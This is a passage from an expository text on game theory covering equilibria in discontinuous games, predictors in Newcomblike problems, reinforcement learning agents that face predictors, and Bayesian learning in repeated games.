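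In 1990, Leo Simon and William Zame proposed treating the tie-breaking rule as part of the solution. At each point where payoffs jump, their method allows any payoffs that are limits of nearby payoffs, or averages of such limits. They proved that if the action sets are compact and the payoffs are bounded and continuous except at the jumps, some choice of these payoffs gives the game a mixed equilibrium. Hassidim and colleagues use this theorem to show that their auctions of several items always have a mixed equilibrium under some tie-breaking rule.

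The following calculation, which is original to this text, applies the method to the Sion–Wolfe game by changing only the draws where y = x + 1/2. If the minimiser wins these draws, there is an equilibrium with a payoff of 1/3. The maximiser plays 0 and 1 with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3, and the minimiser plays 1/2 and 1 with the same probabilities. If the maximiser wins them, there is an equilibrium with a payoff of 1/2. The maximiser plays 0, 1/2 and 1 with probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, and the minimiser plays 0.45, 0.9 and 1 with the same probabilities.

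The choice of rule therefore changes what the players earn. This may be acceptable if the original rule was only a modelling convenience, but an auctioneer's published tie-breaking rule is part of the game.

Under this method, a player can also fail to choose an action that is obviously best. Suppose a player chooses a number from 0 to 1 and receives that number as a payoff, except that choosing 0 gives a payoff of 2. The best choice is 0. But choices near 0 give payoffs near 0, so the method allows the payoff of 2 to be replaced with 0, and the player then chooses 1. Khan and colleagues give a two-player version of this problem and show that the problem remains in a stricter version of the method that Bich and Laraki (2017) proposed in *On the existence of approximate equilibria and sharing rule solutions*.

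### Probabilities without countable additivity

Khan and colleagues keep the payoffs unchanged and allow more mixed strategies. Ordinary probabilities are countably additive, which means that the probability that one of an infinite sequence of mutually exclusive events happens is the sum of their probabilities. Khan and colleagues require this only for finitely many events. A player can then choose "a number just below 1/2", which has probability 1 of falling between 1/2 − ε and 1/2 for every positive ε, but probability 0 of being any particular number. In the number game, a player can choose an integer that has probability 1 of exceeding 1,000, a million or any other given integer.

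They prove that every game with bounded payoffs has an equilibrium in these finitely additive strategies, even with any number of players, any set of actions, and payoffs that are discontinuous anywhere.

The proof uses compactness. Suppose there are finitely many players. If each may use only a finite set of actions, Nash's theorem gives an equilibrium. For each choice of finite action sets and each ε, collect the ε-equilibria of all finite games that include at least those actions. Any finite number of these collections share a member, because an equilibrium of one larger finite game with all the required actions belongs to each of them. The set of finitely additive probabilities is compact, so some profile is in the closure of every collection. No single action can improve on this profile, because every action eventually appears in the finite games. Convergence here means that the expected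 value of every bounded function converges, including functions with jumps, so payoffs can't change suddenly in the limit.

This works well in one of their examples. A shop must locate between 0 and 0.8 on a street of length 1, and its rival between 0.8 and 1. Customers are spread evenly and go to the nearer shop. If both shops locate at 0.8, they split the customers equally. The first shop would get nearly 80% of them by locating just to the left of its rival, but it could always gain a little by moving closer. The game has no ordinary equilibrium, but it has an ε-equilibrium for every positive ε. In the finitely additive equilibrium, the first shop is just below 0.8, its rival is at 0.8 or just above it, and they get 80% and 20% of the customers.

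In the number game, if each player's number is certain to exceed every given integer, a player who switches to any particular integer is certain to lose. These strategies don't determine which player's number is larger, however, so every expected payoff from −1 to 1 is possible in equilibrium. Khan and colleagues can narrow the payoffs to −1, 0 and 1 by accepting only limits of equilibria in finite games. The payoff then depends on whether one player can name larger numbers than the other in those finite games, and if so, which one.

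The payoff of the Sion–Wolfe game is similarly ambiguous. It is 2/5 if both players have the same finite approximations, but 1/3 if the minimiser can always get closer to 1/2 from below. Khan and colleagues conclude that a game on a continuum is incomplete until we say which large finite games it represents. Aspect and Ewerhart conclude more cautiously that finite approximations can be a poor guide to an infinite game.

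No program can choose an integer by a finitely additive strategy of this kind. The probabilities that a program prints 1, 2, 3 and so on add up to the probability that it prints an integer, so they can't all be zero if it is certain to print one. The theorem also covers only deviations to single actions. An equilibrium in the number game can give a player −1, and that player can't improve by naming any particular integer, even though the players' individual strategies are also consistent with a draw.

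### Smoothing on an interval

Logit responses removed the jumps in the finite games and gave an equilibrium at every precision λ. They also give an equilibrium at every λ in the Sion–Wolfe game, but none of these is close to being a Nash equilibrium. The derivations in the rest of this section are original to this text.

On an interval, a logit response is a density instead of a list of probabilities. If U(x) is the maximiser's expected payoff from x, the response is

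p(x) = exp(λU(x)) / ∫₀¹ exp(λU(t)) dt.

The minimiser's density has the same form, with the sign of the payoff reversed. To prove that consistent densities exist, we again need a continuous map on a compact, convex set.

**The densities are bounded.** Payoffs lie between −1 and 1, so neither density can exceed exp(2λ).

**The responses are continuous.** Moving x by a small distance d changes the result only if y is near x or near x + 1/2. The minimiser's density is bounded, so the maximiser's expected payoff changes by at most 4 exp(2λ)d. The response p therefore has no jumps, and its slope is at most 4λ exp(4λ). The same bounds hold for the minimiser.

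**A fixed point exists.** The pairs of densities that satisfy both bounds form a convex set, which is compact when the distance between two densities is their largest difference. The response map is continuous and sends this set into itself, so Schauder's theorem, which extends Brouwer's theorem to infinite-dimensional spaces, gives a fixed point for every finite λ.

The two regrets still add up to at least 2/21, since that bound holds for every pair of strategies. For densities, we can prove a much larger bound of 1. A minimiser who uses a density plays exactly 1 with probability zero, so the maximiser could win with probability one by playing x = 1. Let A be the probability that the maximiser plays below 1/2. The expected payoff is 2A − 1 if the minimiser plays y = 1 and 1 − 2A if the minimiser plays y = 1/2. These are negatives of each other, so at least one is zero or less. If the expected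 payoff is u, the maximiser's regret is therefore 1 − u and the minimiser's is at least u, so they add up to at least 1.

At λ = 0, both players choose uniformly, the maximiser's expected payoff is 1/4, and the regrets are 3/4 and 1/4. These already add up to 1, so increasing the precision λ cannot reduce the total. But in a finite game, each logit player's regret is at most ln(n)/λ, where n is the number of actions, so it goes to zero as λ grows. This bound does not limit regret when there are infinitely many actions.

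The formula also implicitly uses the uniform distribution as a reference, since it treats all equally long parts of the interval as equally likely when λ = 0. We could instead use a reference distribution that gives positive probability to 0, 1/2 and 1. Logit players could then play these numbers exactly, which can bring total regret below 1, but never below 2/21.

Another way to smooth a game is to require every action to have some positive probability. *The Existence of Perfect Equilibrium in Discontinuous Games* shows that this can make a game lose better-reply security, so Reny's theorem may not apply to the smoothed game even if it applied to the original.

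### Smoothing without a largest number

In the number game, the basic logit formula doesn't define a response. Every payoff is at least −1, so every integer has a weight of at least exp(−λ). The weights of the infinitely many integers therefore add up to infinity, and we can't turn them into probabilities. At λ = 0, the formula would require all integers to be equally likely, which no ordinary probability distribution allows.

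A reference distribution solves this problem. We multiply each weight exp(λU(n)) by a reference probability r(n), such as 1/2ⁿ. Payoffs are bounded, so no integer's probability can exceed exp(2λ) times its reference probability. This keeps the probability from shifting to ever larger integers, so the fixed-point argument works again.

The equilibrium then depends on the reference distribution. The calculation is easiest if the players name positive real numbers. Let R(t) be the reference probability of a number below t, and F(t) the probability that a player names one in a symmetric logit equilibrium. Naming t has an expected payoff of 2F(t) − 1, so the logit rule gives

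F′(t) = R′(t) exp(λ(2F(t) − 1)) / Z,

where Z makes the total probability 1. Solving this equation shows that the median number m satisfies

R(m) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ)).

For an exponential reference distribution with a mean of 1,000, the median is 1,000 × ln(1 + exp(λ)). It is about 693 at λ = 0, 1,313 at λ = 1 and 10,000 at λ = 10, and it keeps growing with λ. If the reference mean is a million, these medians are 1,000 times larger. At every λ, each player earns 0 on average but could get as close to 1 as desired by naming a large enough number, so each player's regret is 1.

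## A predictor that reacts to a player's probabilities

The Sion–Wolfe game has no equilibrium because its payoffs are discontinuous and its players have infinitely many actions. A game with only two actions can also lack an equilibrium if its payoffs depend partly on what someone predicts. Nash's theorem doesn't cover such games because it assumes that payoffs depend only on the players' actions.

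### A threshold at one half

This example is original to this text. A player has two actions, H and T, and chooses H with probability p. A predictor reads p exactly but can't foresee which action will be drawn. H yields 1 if the predictor sees that p is at most 1/2, and 0 otherwise. T always yields 1/2.

The prediction is consistent only if p is a best response to the predictor's reading of p. If the reading is at most 1/2, H has a higher payoff than T, so the only best response is p = 1. If the reading is above 1/2, H has a lower payoff than T, so the only best response is p = 0. No p is therefore a best response to the predictor's reading of it. Regret is smallest at p = 1/2, where the player takes the worse action half the time and has a regret of 1/4.

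A logit player has no fixed point either. It responds with 1 / (1 + exp(−λ/2)) to any reading up to 1/2 and with 1 / (1 + exp(λ/2)) to any higher reading. For every λ above 0, the first number is above 1/2 and the second is below it. With λ = 1 they are 0.62 and 0.38, and with λ = 0.1 they are about 0.51 and 0.49. Lowering λ adds noise and narrows the gap between the two numbers, but they are equal only at λ = 0. Any other regular response rule also has no fixed point, because it gives the better action a probability above 1/2.

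In the two-road game, payoffs changed smoothly with the prediction and the jump was in the driver's response, so a smoother response removed it. Here the payoffs jump when p crosses the threshold, so Brouwer's theorem doesn't apply, even though the logit rule is a continuous function of payoffs. The player's mistakes don't smooth out this jump, because the p that the predictor reads already includes them.

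### Smoothing the predictor

Suppose instead that H yields a payoff of 1 with probability r(p), which falls continuously from 1 to 0 as p rises and equals 1/2 at p = 1/2. At p = 1/2, both actions have an expected payoff of 1/2, so every mixture is a best response, including p = 1/2 itself. The logit rule also returns exactly 1/2 there for every λ.

The location of the fixed point depends on where r(p) equals 1/2. If r falls linearly from 1 at p = 0.5 to 0 at p = 0.6, the fixed point is 0.55 for exact best responses and about 0.54 for a logit player with λ = 1.

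A predictor's reaction can be continuous even if the predictor isn't deliberately lenient. If it misreads p by a random error uniformly distributed between −0.01 and 0.01, r falls linearly from 1 at p = 0.49 to 0 at p = 0.51. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, point out that even a predictor with the player's source code may be unable to extract exact probabilities from it. Such a predictor can still run the program many times and count how often H comes up, which makes its reaction continuous. For example, if it runs the program 101 times and pays for H only if H comes up at most 50 times, it pays half the time at p = 0.5 and about 16% of the time at p = 0.55.

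The predictor can also keep its sharp threshold if it may randomise at exactly p = 1/2. If it rewards H half the time at that point, the player is indifferent, so 1/2 is again a fixed point for both exact and logit players. A reflective oracle can also randomise when a program's probability equals the threshold in the query.

| Player | Predictor with a fixed reaction at 1/2 | Predictor that reacts continuously or may randomise at 1/2 |
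|---|---|---|
| Exact best response, any mixture when indifferent | No fixed point | p = 1/2 |
| Exact best response, always H when indifferent | No fixed point | No fixed point |
| Logit response, λ above 0 | No fixed point | p = 1/2 |

The predictor therefore has to change in every case. Smoothing the player's response as well only determines how an indifferent player breaks ties. A fixed point may still be hard to reach. Repeated full logit responses converge to 1/2 only if λ is below about 0.5 with the 101-run predictor, but for any λ below 4 with a predictor that runs the program once.

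*When wishful thinking works* (AlexMennen, 2018) describes the same structure for beliefs and credits the idea to Scott Garrabrant. Let φ be the statement "you assign φ a probability below 1/2". If you assign less than 1/2, φ is true, and otherwise it is false, so no probability you assign is accurate. If φ's true probability is instead 1 minus the one you assign, 1/2 is accurate. Brouwer's theorem guarantees an accurate assignment whenever the true probabilities depend continuously on the assigned ones. More than one assignment can be accurate. For example, if a placebo works exactly when the patient expects it to, the patient would be right to expect either success or failure, and may as well adopt the more pleasant belief.

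### Death in Damascus

Decision theorists reached the same problem through a story that Allan Gibbard and William Harper discussed in the 1970s. In the story, you can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and you die if Death is in the same city tomorrow. Death has already chosen a city by predicting where you will be.

If you can't randomise, neither city is a ratifiable choice, because deciding on either one is evidence that Death is waiting there. Heads and Tails in Matching Pennies are not ratifiable for the same reason.

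Bell and colleagues let you randomise. Death sees your probabilities, which they call your policy, but not the result of the draw. A policy is ratifiable if every action it uses is optimal given that Death has predicted that policy. Survival is worth 10 and death 0, and Death goes to each city with the same probability as you do. If you go to Aleppo with probability a, the expected value of choosing Aleppo is 10(1 − a) and that of choosing Damascus is 10a. These are equal only at a = 1/2, which is the only ratifiable policy and also the best one. If a coin flip sends you to Aleppo, you have no reason to change your mind, because Death knew only that the chance was 1/2.

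Letting the traveller randomise does not by itself guarantee a ratifiable policy. Death's reaction in this version is continuous, but suppose he instead always went to the likelier city, and to Damascus in a tie. The traveller would then prefer Aleppo whenever a is at most 1/2 and Damascus whenever it is higher, so no policy would be ratifiable.

Bell and colleagues use Kakutani's theorem to prove that a ratifiable policy exists whenever outcomes depend continuously on the policy. They define a ratifiable policy as one that meets the fixed-point condition from the threshold example. No such policy exists in that example because the outcomes do not depend continuously on the policy.

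Critics object that ratifiability requires players to treat their own choice as evidence while they are still making it. Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn argued that people can't sensibly assign probabilities to options they are still deciding between. In *Self reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, Gaifman (1999) derives similar restrictions on predicting one's own choices from a general principle against circular reasoning. Levi and Spohn's objection has less force in Bell and colleagues' setting, where the probabilities belong to a policy that the predictor reads, so the player doesn't need a belief about what they will do.

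### Whether a predictor may punish randomising

In Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, you can take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent box containing $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that you would take only the opaque box. Weber (2016), in *A Robust Resolution of Newcomb's Paradox*, points to an endnote in which Nozick added that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if you randomise.

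Only some predictors need Nozick's rule. Suppose the predictor fills the opaque box whenever you are at least 50% likely to take only that box. You could then take only that box exactly half the time and average $1,000,500, which is more than the $1,000,000 you would get by always doing so. Nozick's rule prevents this. But if the predictor fills the box with the same probability p that you take it alone, you average p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000. This is highest at p = 1, so you gain nothing by randomising and the rule is unnecessary.

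Bell and colleagues note that in most versions the predictor forecasts the action itself with some fixed accuracy, and the player can't randomise unpredictably. They consider their own version more realistic for AI systems, which can at least act pseudo-randomly while their source code reveals the probabilities. This holds only if the source code doesn't also reveal the random seed.

A penalty for randomising doesn't necessarily remove a fixed point. Suppose Death also deducts 20 from your payoff if he predicts that you will randomise at all. With even odds, both cities are worth −15, so neither is better and the policy is still ratifiable. Always going to one city is worth more, 0, but is still not ratifiable. In rock-paper-scissors with a penalty for randomising, a player could avoid the penalty by switching to a single action. Here the penalty depends on the prediction, which a last-minute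 switch doesn't change. The penalty jumps as soon as p leaves 0 or 1, but it lowers both payoffs equally, and only a jump in the difference between payoffs can remove a fixed point.

### Psychological games

People also react to what others expect of them. *Psychological Games and Sequential Rationality* (Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti, 1989) introduced games in which payoffs depend on beliefs as well as actions. These may include beliefs about other people's beliefs, and so on without end. *Dynamic psychological games* (Battigalli and Dufwenberg, 2009) extended this approach to games played over time, partly to model emotions and reciprocity.

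In a psychological equilibrium, each player plays a best response and every belief at every level is correct. A player who considers deviating treats everyone's beliefs as fixed, just as the player in the threshold example treated the predictor's reading as fixed.

An equilibrium exists in every finite game of this kind if payoffs are continuous in beliefs. The strategy profile determines the correct beliefs, which change continuously with it, so the expected payoff of each action also changes continuously with the profile. With beliefs held fixed, a player's expected payoff is still linear in their own probabilities, so the rest of Nash's proof still applies.

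*Language-based Games* (Bjorndahl, Halpern and Pass, 2013) gives a simple example. Bob wants to propose to Alice, but only as a surprise. If Alice thinks he will propose with probability α, proposing is worth 1 − α to him and waiting is worth α. In the only equilibrium, Bob proposes with probability 1/2 and α = 1/2.

Geanakoplos (1996), in *The Hangman's Paradox and Newcomb's Paradox as Psychological Games*, applied the framework to Newcomb's problem. An extra option makes the player worse off, even though it is better whatever the prediction, because having it changes what the predictor expects. In an ordinary one-player decision, an extra option can't hurt the player.

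### Beliefs that come in a few levels

Bjorndahl and colleagues doubt that people's feelings respond to every small change in a probability. In their language-based games, payoffs depend on which statements in a chosen language are true. If the language can express "Bob is certain that Alice will defect" but no finer degree of belief, a change in Bob's belief can affect payoffs only when he becomes certain or stops being certain.

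They show that such a game may have no equilibrium, using a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma that they call indignant altruism. The ordinary payoffs are as follows, with Alice's first.

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Alice defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Neither player wants to defect when the other expects it. If Bob is certain that Alice will defect, defecting gives her −1 whatever he does. The same rule applies to Bob when Alice is certain that he will defect.

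Suppose Alice cooperates with positive probability in equilibrium. Bob's beliefs are correct, so he isn't certain that she will defect, and the ordinary payoffs apply. Defecting is then strictly better for her, so she shouldn't cooperate at all. Now suppose she never cooperates. Bob is certain of this, so defecting gives her −1 and cooperating gives her at least 0, which means she should cooperate. Both cases lead to a contradiction whatever Bob's strategy is, so no equilibrium exists.

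This is the threshold example with the threshold moved to the edge, which changes the effect of smoothing. The following calculations are original to this text. A logit player always cooperates with some positive probability, so neither player is certain that the other will defect. The ordinary payoffs therefore always apply, and the game has a logit equilibrium at every λ. Each player cooperates with probability 0.23 when λ = 1, and about once in 22,000 games when λ = 10. As λ grows, these equilibria approach mutual defection, which is not an equilibrium. McKelvey and Palfrey's theorem that such limits are Nash equilibria does not apply here because it relies on continuous payoffs.

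This remedy works only because the jump is at a probability that noisy players never reach. Suppose indignation instead starts when the other player puts the chance of defection above 90%. Logit players with λ up to about 2 still cooperate at least 10% of the time, so they have an equilibrium. More precise players would cooperate less than 10% of the time, but then cooperation would be the better choice and they would choose it more than 50% of the time, so they have no equilibrium.

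Bjorndahl and colleagues suggest that the problem may be Nash equilibrium rather than coarse beliefs. In an equilibrium, Alice must choose knowing that Bob knows her strategy, which can't satisfy a player who wants to do something unexpected. The paper therefore also considers rationalisable strategies, which are the ones players could choose if rationality were common belief. Players can choose these strategies even when they are wrong about each other's choices. In indignant altruism, both actions are rationalisable. Alice can cooperate because she thinks Bob is certain she will defect, or defect because she thinks he expects her to cooperate.

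Even this weaker requirement can fail. In another version of the proposal, Bob proposes only if Alice doesn't suspect it, doesn't suspect that he thinks she suspects it, and so on forever. Suppose rationality is common belief and Alice has no suspicion at any level. She is then sure that Bob won't propose. But she knows that a rational Bob holds back only if he thinks she might have a suspicion at some level, so she has a suspicion one level higher. This contradicts the assumption, so she must have some suspicion. She then considers it possible that Bob rationally proposes. But he would do that only if he thought she might have no suspicion, which the first half of the argument has ruled out. Therefore neither proposing nor waiting is rationalisable.

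This argument fails if there are only finitely many levels of suspicion. Bjorndahl and colleagues prove that a rationalisable strategy exists in every game whose payoffs depend on finitely many statements.

### Learning against a predictor

Bell and colleagues study a reinforcement learning agent that has to discover its payoffs by trial and error. Their motivating example is a self-driving car. On a given day, careful driving may prevent accidents without adding much time to the trip. But if other drivers learn that such cars are always careful, they may cut in front of the cars, so the result depends on the car's policy as well as on its action that day. The model allows any reaction to the policy because the other drivers need not respond rationally.

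These agents keep a running estimate of each action's value. A softmax agent chooses by applying the logit rule to these estimates, usually with a precision that rises over time. An ε-greedy agent takes the action with the highest estimate, except when it occasionally explores at random, which it does less often over time.

"Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments" proves that if a value-based reinforcement learning agent eventually takes only the actions with the highest estimated values, and its estimates become accurate whenever its policy settles, then it can converge only to a ratifiable policy. If some action in the limiting policy were worse than another given that policy, the estimates would eventually reflect this and the agent would stop taking the worse action.

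The agent can therefore fail to learn the best policy. In this version of Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one, whatever the prediction. The only ratifiable policy is to take both, which earns 5, while always taking one box earns 10. An agent that stops exploring too early can avoid this result, because its policy only has to satisfy a weaker condition: all the actions it actually takes must be equally good. Any policy that always takes the same action meets this condition.

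The agent may also fail to converge. An ε-greedy agent can't converge in Death in Damascus, because the only ratifiable policy is 50–50 and the agent always favours one city. In an asymmetric version, where meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0, the only ratifiable policy is to go to Aleppo with probability 2/3. In experiments, softmax agents reliably learned this policy if their precision rose slowly enough.

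A softmax agent can fail to converge even if its precision rises slowly. Bell and colleagues constructed the Repellor Problem to show this. It has three actions, and payoffs depend continuously on the policy. The only ratifiable policy is to play all three equally often. Near that policy, however, an action's payoff increases with its own probability, so any small lead in probability grows. Bell and colleagues prove that a softmax agent whose precision rises slowly almost surely never converges in this problem.

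They conjecture that the same happens in a version of rock-paper-scissors where the opponent chooses its action with the agent's probabilities. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. In five simulated runs of an ε-greedy agent, even the long-run action frequencies kept oscillating, with longer and longer periods. The ratifiable policy is to play all three actions with equal probability, which earns −3 on average. Always playing rock would earn 0, because every game would be a draw, but the agent would then discover that paper wins.

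Bell and colleagues prove that if an agent's policy keeps switching between single actions but its action frequencies settle, the actions it keeps using must be equally good when each is played with certainty. This rules out a lasting mixture in the asymmetric version of Death in Damascus, where always going to Aleppo earns 5 and always staying in Damascus earns 0.

Their convergence theorem needs accurate estimates, and a sharp threshold can prevent these. The following argument is original to this text. Suppose a softmax agent with a fixed λ plays the threshold example and estimates H by its average past payoff. When the estimate is at most 1/2, so is p, so H yields 1 and the estimate rises. When the estimate is above 1/2, H yields 0 and the estimate falls. The estimate and p therefore both converge to 1/2, even though no p is a fixed point. If p stayed at exactly 1/2, H would always yield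 1, but the agent's record mixes payoffs from both sides of the threshold in equal proportions. Averaging over time has the same effect as a predictor that randomises at 1/2.

### Agents that evaluate whole policies

A later paper, *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021), studies environments that can simulate the agent and react to what it would do. It argues that an agent needs to reflect on its own behaviour to do well across many such environments, and proposes measuring this ability by the agent's average performance.

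In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), Aryal, Azam and colleagues built an agent that assigns values to policies instead of actions. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of decision-making in which an agent considers a set of possible environments without assigning probabilities to all of them, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case value. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box contains $1 and the opaque box contains $10 or nothing. If the predictor's accuracy is α and the agent takes only the opaque box with probability p, the predictor fills that box with probability p(2α − 1) + 1 − α. Raising p from 0 to 1 adds $10(2α − 1) to the expected contents of the opaque box but loses the $1 in the transparent box. One-boxing is better when α is above 0.55, and the simulated agent switched to one-boxing at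 that point.

The agent in this experiment knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn, and the worst-case rule made no difference. Any agent that calculated the value of each policy would have done the same. Aryal and colleagues call their system a proof of concept. They also state, without giving figures, that it plays optimally in both versions of Death in Damascus.

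An agent that evaluates whole policies needs a best policy to exist, but it doesn't need a fixed point. Against the sharp predictor in the threshold example, it would choose p = 1/2 and earn 3/4 on average, since H pays 1 there. If H paid 1 only when p was strictly below 1/2, the agent could get arbitrarily close to 3/4 by moving p towards 1/2, but no policy would be best. Bell and colleagues note that a best policy always exists if outcomes depend continuously on the policy, as they do with the predictor that runs the program once. The best policy against that predictor is p = 1/4, which earns about 0.56, while the fixed point at p = 1/2 earns 0.5.

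## Bayesian players who learn to predict each other

Players who meet repeatedly can try to learn each other's strategies from past play. In a repeated game, the same players play a finite game in every round and see all past actions. A strategy for the repeated game gives a player's action probabilities after every possible history. Players discount the future, so a payoff one round later is worth δ times as much, where the discount factor δ is less than 1.

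A Bayesian player starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the strategies the other players might be using. The player updates this prior by Bayes' rule after each round and always plays a best response to the updated beliefs.

### Kalai and Lehrer's theorem

A prior contains a grain of truth if it gives positive weight to the strategies that the other players actually use. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that Bayesian players whose priors meet this condition eventually predict future play accurately, and that for every positive ε, their play comes to resemble an ε-equilibrium of the repeated game. Players need to know their own payoffs but not anyone else's.

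A standard argument shows why the predictions become accurate. Suppose Even's prior gives weight c to Odd's true strategy. Even's forecast is a weighted average over strategies, so it gives every sequence of Odd's actions at least c times its true probability. Poor forecasts tend to lower the forecast probability of the actual sequence relative to its true probability, but this ratio can't fall below c. With two actions, the expected sum of squared forecast errors over all rounds is therefore at most ln(1/c)/2. For c = 1/1,000 this is about 3.5, so the expected number of rounds with an error above 0.1 is at most about 345, however long the game lasts.

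Forecasts can stay wrong about histories that never occur. A player may avoid an action because of a false belief about how the opponent would react. Play then looks the same as in an equilibrium where the opponent would react that way, so the theorem's conclusion that play resembles an equilibrium still holds.

### A small set of strategies for the Prisoner's Dilemma

Leike et al. and Wyeth et al. both illustrate the condition with a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The set contains a strategy gₜ for every round t, which cooperates before round t and defects from then on. It also contains g∞, which never defects first. All these strategies defect forever once either player has defected.

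If both players' priors cover only this set, each expects permanent defection after any defection, and the best response to that is to defect too. Each player then only has to decide when to defect first if both have cooperated so far, and every such choice gives a strategy in the set. A prior that gives every strategy in the set positive weight therefore contains a grain of truth.

The following examples are original to this text. The payoffs are again 3 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. When only one player defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The discount factor is 0.9. Suppose each player gives g∞ a weight of 1/2 and gives g₁, g₂, g₃, … weights of 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, …. Cooperating for as long as the other does yields an expected discounted total of about 20, compared with 13 for defecting at once, so both play g∞. After five rounds of cooperation,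 each is 97% sure that the other is playing g∞.

Suppose each player gives g₁₀ a weight of 90% and spreads the other 10% over the rest of the set. Each plans to defect one round earlier than it thinks the other probably will, so both play g₉. Both are surprised in round 9, but from then on they correctly predict defection forever. Their priors also contain a grain of truth, and the players again reach an equilibrium, though a much worse one.

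Leike and colleagues point out that adding just one strategy to the set, Tit for Tat, can put a player's best response outside it. Tit for Tat cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last action. A patient player who has defected may want to cooperate again, even while the opponent retaliates, in case the opponent forgives. Neither Tit for Tat nor any of the original strategies does this.

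### Why larger sets usually fail

The grain of truth problem is to find a reasonably large set of strategies that contains the best responses to priors over that same set. Very small sets can meet the best-response condition trivially. If the set contains only one equilibrium strategy for each player, every prior is correct from the start and nobody learns anything. The set of all strategies also contains every best response, but it is uncountable, so no prior can give each member positive weight.

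Foster and Young describe a natural prior with which players fail to learn to predict each other. In repeated Matching Pennies, each player assumes that the other tosses a coin with a fixed but unknown probability of Heads, and considers every probability from 0 to 1 possible. The players are myopic, meaning they care only about the current round. If Odd has played Heads in 6 of the first 10 rounds, and Even started with a uniform prior, Even puts the chance of Heads at 7/12 and plays Heads for certain. Odd also plays one side for certain in nearly every round, so both players are wrong to assume that the other is tossing a coin.

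The economist John Nachbar showed in 1997 and 2005 that this difficulty is general. Wyeth and colleagues summarise his result as four conditions that no set of strategies can satisfy together in games such as repeated Matching Pennies:

- Players learn to predict each other.
- The set stays the same under simple changes to its strategies, such as exchanging Heads and Tails.
- For every randomising strategy in the set, there is a deterministic one in the set that takes only actions to which the first gives more than some fixed probability.
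- Every player has a nearly best response in the set.

In outline, suppose Even has a nearly best response in the set. By the third condition, the set also has a deterministic strategy s that uses only actions from that response, so s must be nearly optimal too. By the second condition, the set contains a strategy for Odd that always plays the opposite of s, so Even loses every round by playing s against it. But Even learns to predict this deterministic opponent and could then win every round, so s isn't nearly optimal, which is a contradiction.

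### Players with slightly uncertain payoffs

Nachbar's theorem restricts the sets of strategies that players consider. Foster and Young allow any beliefs and any method of learning, but assume the players are slightly uncertain about each other's payoffs.

The argument begins with a game of Matching Pennies played for treats instead of money. If both players show Heads, Odd buys Even an ice cream, and if both show Tails, Odd buys Even a milkshake. If the coins differ, Even buys Odd either a cola or a bag of chips. Neither player knows how much the other likes each treat.

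Suppose the players are myopic and Odd's forecast, after ten rounds, is that Even will play Heads with probability 0.127. Odd has a reason to randomise only if

0.127 u(buying ice cream) + 0.873 u(eating chips) = 0.127 u(drinking cola) + 0.873 u(buying a milkshake),

where u is Odd's payoff. If nature drew these payoffs from a continuous distribution, the equation holds with probability zero. There are only countably many possible histories, each with one forecast, so the probability that Odd is ever indifferent is also zero. The same is true of Even.

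Each player therefore chooses one side with certainty in every round, and one of them loses. The loser must have given the opponent's actual choice a probability of no more than about 1/2, or they would have chosen the other side. So the loser's forecast is off by about 1/2 or more in every round. Foster and Young credit this kind of argument for myopic players to James Jordan.

Their own theorem also covers players who plan ahead. It starts from a finite two-player zero-sum game in which every equilibrium gives all actions positive probability. Before the first round, nature adds an independent random number between −r/2 and r/2 to every payoff. These numbers come from a continuous distribution and stay the same throughout the game. The theorem assumes the following:

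- Both players know the distribution, but each sees only their own payoffs.
- Each player sees all past actions and bases forecasts on nothing else.
- After every history, each player's strategy is exactly optimal given their forecasts.
- The discount factors can be any numbers from 0 up to but not including 1, and can differ between the players.

A player learns to predict if the average squared difference between their forecasts and the opponent's actual probabilities goes to zero. This definition allows occasional bad forecasts. Foster and Young prove that if r is small enough, for almost all payoffs, with probability 1, at least one player never learns to predict and play never settles near a Nash equilibrium.

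Planning ahead complicates the proof because patient players could follow predictable patterns for a while. Suppose both players in Matching Pennies, with payoffs of 1 and −1, did learn to predict each other. Both forecasts would then be almost exactly right for long stretches of rounds. Each player can guarantee about 0 by tossing a fair coin, and one player's gain is nearly the other's loss, so both must expect about 0 from then on. Both must therefore randomise in every round of the stretch, because if one were almost certain to play Heads in some round, the other would foresee it, win that round and toss coins afterwards, for an expected total well above 0.

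A player who randomises throughout the stretch must be indifferent between playing Heads every time and playing Tails every time. If the stretch is long enough, any increase in the player's payoffs from Heads makes playing Heads every time better relative to playing Tails every time. The player can therefore be indifferent at no more than one level of those payoffs, and a continuous distribution gives that level probability zero.

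Foster and Young say in their manuscript that the bad forecasts occur in almost every period, but in the published abstract they claim only that these occur "a positive fraction of the time". The theorem also extends beyond zero-sum games. Adding normally distributed random numbers to the payoffs of any finite game has a positive probability of producing a game where prediction fails.

An outside observer might not notice the failure. In fictitious play, for example, both players choose Heads about half the time in the long run. The failure is in each player's forecast of what the opponent has decided to do in the next round.

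The private payments in Harsanyi's purification argument also came from a continuous distribution, but they were drawn anew for each game, so the opponent always faced real uncertainty. Foster and Young's players keep the same payoffs forever. Players with fixed payoffs can't learn to predict each other, but players whose payoffs keep changing can, by an argument original to this text. Suppose myopic players in Matching Pennies receive new private shocks to their payoffs in every round and forecast from past frequencies. This is stochastic fictitious play, so the frequencies approach a quantal response equilibrium. Each player's probability of Heads varies continuously with the opponent's record, so it approaches the same equilibrium, and the forecasts become accurate.

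*Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* keeps the players' tastes fixed but requires their strategies to be only ε-best replies, rather than exact best replies, to their current beliefs. Each player holds a hypothesis about the opponents' strategies, tests it often against their recent actions and replaces it when it fails.

### A set that contains its own best responses

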